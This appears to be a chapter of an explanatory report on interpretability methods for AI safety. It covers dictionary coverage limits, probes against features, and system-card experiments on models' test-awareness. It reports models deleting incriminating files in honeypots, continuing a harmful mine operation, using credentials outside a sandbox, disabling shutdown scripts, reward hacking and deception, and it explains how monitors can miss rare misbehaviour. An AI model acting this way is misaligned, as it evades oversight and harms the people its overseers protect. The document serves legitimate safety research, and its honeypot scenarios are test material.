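The measures that researchers use to judge a dictionary are averages over ordinary text, and a simple calculation shows how little they reveal about rare behaviour. Suppose that a model has a mechanism that is active on one token in ten million, perhaps because it responds to an unusual phrase, and that the dictionary has missed it completely. When researchers replace the model's activity with the dictionary's version, the loss on that token rises by 10 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss. A rise of 10 means that the model gives the right token about 22,000 times less probability than before.) The effect on the average is

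10 nats × (1 / 10,000,000) = 0.000001 nats

or one millionth of a nat. The best of the three Pythia-70M dictionaries compared earlier raised the loss by 0.01, which is 10,000 times as much. Training has the same blind spot, because it rewards a dictionary for reducing its average error, and a feature for this mechanism would reduce it by almost nothing.

Using more text helps only slowly. Paulo and colleagues ran their models over 10 million tokens to describe features, and a sample of that size has about a 37 per cent chance of not containing the phrase. They wrote each description from forty passages, and collecting forty that contain the phrase would take about 400 million tokens. Detecting the change in loss takes even more text, because the dictionary's ordinary errors also change the loss on every other token. If those changes vary by half a nat from token to token, the noise in the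 average falls to the size of the effect only after about 250 billion tokens.

A researcher can directly test the model on a phrase they already know, but enumerative safety was supposed to find the phrases nobody knows.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Broad coverage can be far from complete if it is only used to suggest where to look. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported one test of this, an auditing game in which teams tried to discover an objective hidden in a language model.

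Methods based on sparse autoencoders at first seemed the best available for this task. Sam Marks, who worked on the game and on the feature circuits described earlier, later wrote in an online discussion that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning without looking inside the model, had turned out to be a good baseline. He took this as a sign that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realised, and that interpretability beats simpler approaches on fewer tasks than he had thought.

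He similarly concedes that simply deleting gendered words from the text also works well for the gender-biased classifier, which he and his colleagues had corrected by removing features.

In an auditing game, the organizers know which objective was planted, so they can check whether the auditors found it. Success shows that a method can find such objectives, but an auditor who finds one bad objective in an ordinary model cannot tell whether there are others.

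### Does Claude behave well because it suspects a test?

Developers also search for leads before they release a model, and publish the results in *system cards*, long reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from 2025, describes one search in detail. The model often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, so it might have been behaving well only because it thought so. The researchers assembled 14 directions in the model's activity that might represent this suspicion:

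- Four were sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour over the course of training. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six were features that the researchers found by ad hoc methods, such as checking what was active when the model remarked on being tested. One was labelled "living in a simulation or dream".
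- Four came from pairs of prompts and needed no dictionary. For one of them, the researchers took the model's activity on "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activity on "The following is a real scenario".

They then pushed the model's activity away from one direction at a time, at every token, and reran the tests. The main test was a set of 100 *honeypots*, scenarios that offer the model a chance to misbehave. In one, an upcoming scan could reveal that the model has been leaking company techniques to students, and a maintenance window would let it delete the files without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete the files, but with one of the prompt-pair directions suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted them.

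| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, an older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% at most, usually 0–5% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

The researchers repeated the honeypot experiment, steering the model equally hard with ten randomly chosen features. The model's remarks about tests became somewhat less common, but it never took a misaligned action. Without this control, the model's deletion of files might have been evidence only that steering hard enough in any direction damages its judgement.

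Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. The company also took the low rates of misbehaviour as a sign that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned", because even under the most effective suppression it behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, was more sensitive to suppression and, with some directions suppressed, misbehaved more often on the honeypots than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic therefore attributes the improvement over training partly to the model's growing awareness of tests and partly to real changes in its behaviour.

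Longer simulated conversations, run by an auditing model, gave similar results. In one, Claude managed a mine whose toxic runoff was reaching villages downstream. The unaltered model identified the scenario as a test and declined to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model kept production going even after a clinic reported 47 cases of acute poisoning.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose the strength of the push by trial and error, that the push may have degraded the model's reasoning, and that some directions may mix suspicion of tests with ethical restraint. The highest rate is also the best result from 14 directions and amounts to eight or nine prompts. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a list of features with suggestive labels.

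The dictionary's contribution is less clear. The model's suspicions were already visible in its plain-English output, and one of the two directions with the broadest effects in the longer conversations came from a pair of one-sentence prompts rather than from the dictionary. But the dictionary did identify a feature that had become more active during training, which a researcher might not have thought to look for.

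### System cards in 2026

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The blogger thezvi quotes the system card's finding, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested led to modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic says the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest, or that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. In thezvi's view, it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

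The methods then became more routine. *White-Box Interpretability*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic trained a dictionary on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used gradients to estimate which features had caused a given action. The feature labels included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automatic system that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and checked them for features linked to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), deception, awareness of being tested and distress. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same approach.

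This kind of monitoring covers many transcripts, but it isn't enumeration, because it uses one layer and a set of concepts that Anthropic chose in advance. Misbehaviour that those concepts don't cover could go unnoticed.

Interpretability also contributed to the findings on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 along with Claude Fable 5, a version with stricter safeguards. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card reports that, according to interpretability analyses, the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, teaching it the rules more clearly would probably not solve the problem. The finding doesn't show how often the model will act this way.

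The overall risk ratings changed for other reasons. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the June card to describe the model's alignment risk as "very low" instead of "low". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for catastrophic risk to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

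The November card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, shows why researchers keep looking inside these models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both versions expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it 3.1 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The lower rate might reflect a large improvement in behaviour, or only that the model is better at recognising tests. Anthropic bases its assessment on a combination of monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability.

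The cards don't give a formula for combining these sources. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low, but calls the risk assessments "a function of vibes".

### Features against simple probes

Recognising when a user intends harm matters for safety, and Google DeepMind's team tested whether features work better for this than a much simpler method, the *linear probe*. A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to find the one direction in a model's activity that best separates two groups.

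Smith and colleagues trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made some harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set.

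Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar collections and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's own activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One feature | Failed to fit the training examples | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
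| Linear probe on the dictionary's version of the activity | 0.002 lower than on the model's own activity | 0.048 lower |

A score of 0.999 means that the probe puts about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, while a score 0.048 lower means about one in 20. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the features and the linear probe.

The researchers had expected the opposite result on unfamiliar prompts, because they thought a detector built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training set. To explain its failure, they suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary may have missed some of the concepts or learned them badly. They also suggest that the dictionary may contain features for the accidental patterns.

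The features did help in one way, by exposing an accidental difference between the two training collections. One of the features that best separated them responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

Marks objects that the comparison doesn't test whether dictionaries break a model's activity down completely. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not give better detectors, because a rule based on a few clear concepts won't necessarily generalise best. That is a fair point about the detectors made from one feature or 20, but it doesn't apply to the last row of the table, where the probe could use everything the dictionary had kept. The drop in the probe's score on unfamiliar prompts means that the dictionary had discarded information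 about harmful intent, and enumerative safety can't work with such a dictionary.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of many more datasets, found that simple methods matched the apparent successes of sparse autoencoders, including at finding accidental patterns in data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers write that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline. One exception, cited by Smith and colleagues, is an Anthropic study which found that features were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, though Smith and colleagues suspect that a better kind of probe would have matched them.

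Since then, practice has changed more than the evidence has. Google DeepMind cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders but still released Gemma Scope 2, and Anthropic began using features in routine monitoring. Neither step involved testing features against simple probes, so neither overturns the 2025 result.

A linear probe is the better first choice for detecting a danger that a developer can name and collect examples of, and it uses little enough compute to run all the time. The strongest remaining argument for a dictionary is that it can sometimes find dangers nobody has collected examples of, which a probe can't.

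### From a lead to a safety claim

Broad coverage comes closer to supporting a claim of existence, that a model contains a certain mechanism, than any of the other three kinds of safety claim. A label alone isn't enough, as the pill neurons show. The claim also needs an intervention that changes the behaviour and a control in which equally strong random interventions don't, but it doesn't need a complete circuit. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments meet this standard for the claim that something in the model links its suspicion that it is being tested to its good behaviour.

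Some leads can be confirmed without intervening on the model. If a monitoring feature flags a transcript in which the model deleted a file it had been told to keep, the transcript itself is the evidence, and the feature only helped someone find it. The developer needs to test the feature's label only to make a claim about why the model deleted the file.

Claims about cause need deeper work than broad coverage provides. A developer who wants to explain why a model deleted a file has to return to the prompt where it happened and rule out other explanations, much as in a case study. To claim that the problem is fixed, the developer also has to account for backup routes to the same behavior, which a catalogue of features doesn't show.

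No one can yet show that a model contains no misaligned mechanisms, and Anthropic doesn't claim to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the company trained these models, and the alignment assessment, which includes interpretability. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects, and that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes. A misaligned mechanism active on one token in ten million would count as this context-dependent kind.

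Monitoring can support a narrower claim about rates. If a feature that reliably detects deception is inactive in all of a million randomly sampled transcripts, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that deception occurs in fewer than about three in a million such transcripts (3 divided by the number sampled). If the feature detects only half of real cases, the limit doubles to six in a million. To know which limit applies, somebody has to test how often the feature misses deception, using examples found some other way.

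## How do researchers argue for putting effort into depth, breadth or both?

Neither a deep case study nor a broad catalogue can yet show that a model has no dangerous mechanisms, so the choice between them partly depends on how far someone expects each to improve. Researchers have argued about this mostly in essays and blog posts from 2025 and 2026, often drawing opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

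### Depth first

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the weight-sparse transformers, wants the field to keep aiming for a full understanding of neural networks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares shallow methods to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs, which gives the programmer a little information at a time and can build up a misleading picture. A proper debugger, he says, often exposes several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help most when behaviour can't separate two explanations, for example when a model may be scheming, or hiding its real aims.

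He also expects future AI to look very different from today's models. A developer who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, like someone who fixes a program by changing settings until the error goes away.

Gao accepts that methods like his can't scale to the largest models, but he argues that they can still show researchers what to look for, because they start with few assumptions about what is inside a network. If the same patterns recur in small models, researchers can build those patterns into faster tools. He also argues that researchers would learn a lot from an interpretable GPT-1 about how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

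Such a long project needs a way to measure its progress, and Gao proposes two kinds of test. For a feature, researchers can write an explanation of when it is active, simulate its activity from the explanation alone, put the simulated activity into the model and see whether performance drops. For a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing or something stricter. Because every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, researchers use weaker ones and tighten them over time. Gao thinks this may weaken the incentive to be strict, since a paper that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older paper that passed an easier one. He wants the field to reward rigour more.

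This answer is only partly convincing. A test on which every method scores zero can't show which of two methods is better, so researchers still have to rely on the weaker tests, whose scores shift with the type of ablation.

One commenter on the post replies that no human could hold all of a model's detail in mind. The same commenter argued that hidden structure could invalidate any answer about a model, and that self-repair makes even approximate arguments hard. The commenter also asks why researchers would still call the goal ambitious if they settle for approximate arguments.

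The commenter nevertheless wants the work to continue, because its results seem more likely than most to apply to very different AI systems. Another commenter defends depth because a model trained against a simple deception detector may learn to evade the detector, whereas someone who understands the cause of the deception could correct it. This commenter considers a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

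### Usefulness first

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind doesn't want to plan around that much time. It gives substantial weight to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, arriving within two to five years. In December 2025, four days before Gao's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering.

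The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for that goal that researchers can attempt today, such as suppressing one current model's awareness of tests. The team tries the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning and training a linear probe, and develops new methods only if these fail. Curiosity-driven projects get a time limit, ideally two weeks. If the researchers haven't found an objective task that confirms their insight by then, they should try another approach or move on.

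The team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024, was one reason for the change. At first it tried to lower their reconstruction error, and it says it learned little from this about whether they described a model in terms people could understand. It learned more by testing them on tasks. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but worse than simple methods at detecting or changing a concept researchers could already name.

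The next day, in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. He said that years of ambitious reverse engineering had been useless there, and that a direction computed from a single pair of prompts had worked instead.

The team also encourages deep investigation of a single strange behaviour, provided that the behaviour matters and the researchers use whatever method works. It is wary of open-ended work on GPT-2 small and toy networks, because the findings may be quirks of those models. It counts a more complete dictionary as progress only if the dictionary helps with a task. The team thinks networks have some readable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that it is content to leave unexplained.

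Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, wrote in his summary that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help, if developers also use other safeguards. If a tool can recognise a concept and its misses are independent, it will miss three uses in a row only once in 1,000 cases. But if deception is among the 10 per cent of concepts it can't recognise, it will miss every use. Nanda said that no single method should be expected to rule out deception, but that finding it with medium reliability would still be very valuable. Wiblin then asked whether one reason a single method might not rule it out is that deception could sit in the part of a model that nobody understands.

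### The objection that task scores drive out understanding

In May 2026 the blogger yogesh argued in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that pragmatic interpretability judges research both by whether researchers learned something real about the model and by whether a chosen number improved. Research on a model's internals is slow and expensive but has to compete with methods that ignore the internals, so, yogesh argued, the projects that survive will be the ones that improved the number, whether or not anybody learned anything.

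As an example, yogesh gives Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which train a model to translate internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic acknowledges that the text could describe things the activity doesn't contain, and that nobody can trace a statement back to the part of the activity that produced it. yogesh concludes that such a tool could fail by both measures.

The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this criticism. It accepts tests of understanding as proxy tasks, such as predicting what an intervention will do or finding a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving. A deep case study could pass such a test. The remaining disagreement is about work whose value nobody can yet demonstrate. The team concedes that the most important insights might come from undirected research and that some of the field should do it, though its own members disagree about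 how much to support.

The post also describes a project that would have struggled under its rules. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character. The DeepMind team says Lindsey's group had unusual judgement and early access to new models, advantages it doesn't expect most readers to have.

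*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes the narrower objection that simple tools only postpone the need for mechanistic understanding until someone has to validate them. A probe for jailbreaks is easy to check because people can judge the text by reading it. In *Gerard Boxo's Shortform*, Boxo considers such probes reasonable but thinks that evaluating a probe for internal deception will require better mechanistic or behavioural methods, because the text alone doesn't show whether the model was deceiving anyone.

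Other researchers would rely more on learned tools. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from December 2025, proposes training specialised AI assistants that are better than people at interpretability. This is close to an argument for putting breadth first, since such an assistant could answer questions about any part of a model. The assistant would also need checking in the way Boxo describes.

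### Several levels at once

In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025), Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that researchers need both depth and breadth. They compare the field to biology, where molecular biologists and ecologists describe living things at different levels, each useful for different purposes. Researchers have learned some things about language models just by watching their behaviour, much as the theory of evolution came largely from observing nature.

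In their scheme, researchers use *unsupervised* methods, such as sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, to generate hypotheses without deciding in advance what to look for. They then use *supervised* methods, such as probes and targeted interventions, to test a specific hypothesis. The pragmatic post describes a project that followed this pattern. Researchers studying hallucinations came across autoencoder features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew about. By strengthening the features, they could make the model invent facts or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

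This is the most practical of the positions, and it explains why broad and deep work need each other. But it doesn't indicate how to divide effort between them. Programs can suggest hypotheses much faster than people can test them, and the language-model agents tried so far have been weakest at designing the tests. The pattern also can't correct omissions, because nobody tests a mechanism that the unsupervised tool missed.

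### Doubt about the whole aim

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) also draw on other sciences but reach the opposite conclusion in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay published by AI Frontiers. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following each molecule, and psychologists rarely explain decisions in terms of individual neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think large AI models are complex systems like the weather and the mind, and that researchers should study them from the top down.

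Their main argument is that an advanced model can't be adequately compressed into an explanation that a person can hold in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short explanation were adequate, they argue, developers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. Shortening an explanation leaves out unusual cases too, and the risks often lie there. They also list techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed, including the Chinchilla study, which took months and produced an explanation that held up less well when the question format changed.

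The compression argument is strong against a single account of a whole model but weaker against an account of one behaviour, which doesn't have to summarise everything else. A terabyte could hold a billion one-kilobyte explanations, though a person reading one a minute would need about 1,900 years to finish them. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a few deep studies, and machines would probably have to read most of any complete catalogue. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, and it applies both to catalogues that describe typical activity and to the DeepMind team's willingness to leave the messy tail unexplained.

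As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. This gives wide control over one property without explaining the mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce spending on mechanistic work but not end it.

Potts (2025) replies to sceptics of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect every number in them. He also credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state-space models, an alternative to the transformer. That would be a practical benefit of studying very small models in depth, although it improved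 capability rather than safety.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, no circuit analysis was involved. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for the time when those tests start to fail.

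In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond to the doubt that there is anything to find by arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They call this a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is much stronger for a network that adds numbers than for one that writes essays.

### Choosing for one project

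A researcher with one project to plan doesn't have to settle these disputes. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, points to a more practical way of thinking. In decision theory, a study is valuable if its result could change what somebody does:

value of a study = expected loss from the best choice now − expected loss from the best choice after the study

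Suppose that a model has disabled a shutdown script in a test (all the numbers here are invented). Its developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model resists being shut down and an 80 per cent chance that it misread its instructions. Releasing the model causes a loss of 100 if it resists shutdown and no loss otherwise. Retraining causes a loss of 10 in either case and removes the problem. Release has an expected loss of 20, so without further evidence the developer would retrain and lose 10. If a study settled the question, the developer would retrain only when necessary, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The study is therefore worth at most 8.

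Reading a model's written reasoning is sometimes enough to explain its behaviour. The DeepMind team investigated a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning showed that it thought it had to finish the problems. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining any circuits.

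The second step was necessary because written reasoning can mislead. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda described models that gave magnesium a larger atomic number than aluminium, but gave aluminium the larger one when asked the reverse. They produced arguments for both answers without mentioning that the order of the question had influenced them. An attribution graph also needs an intervention to confirm it, but it may be enough to explain one answer to one prompt.

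**How high are the stakes?** Suppose the cheap experiment lowers the chance of real resistance in the invented case to 1 per cent. The developer would release the model, with an expected loss of 1, and a perfect study would be worth at most 0.9. If the possible harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the developer would still retrain, and the study would be worth up to 9.9. A detailed study is therefore most valuable when a mistake would do great harm and cheap evidence leaves some doubt.

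How widely a finding needs to apply depends on its purpose. The explanation for Gemini didn't cover every other system. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. A finding about one model is enough for a developer who needs to fix that model this month, but predicting how the next model will behave requires a mechanism that has already turned up in several models, or a method that has worked on several. The DeepMind team thinks most safety-relevant results from today's models are useful for later ones because they show which methods work.

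The choice depends partly on how much researcher time is available. Gao's team spent about a day on each of its simplest circuits, after training special models, while the Chinchilla study took months and explained only the end of one circuit. Annotating a graph automatically costs cents, so a researcher can look at many prompts before choosing one to study closely. Testing will take most of the time, and a project that leaves no time for it should start with a narrower question.
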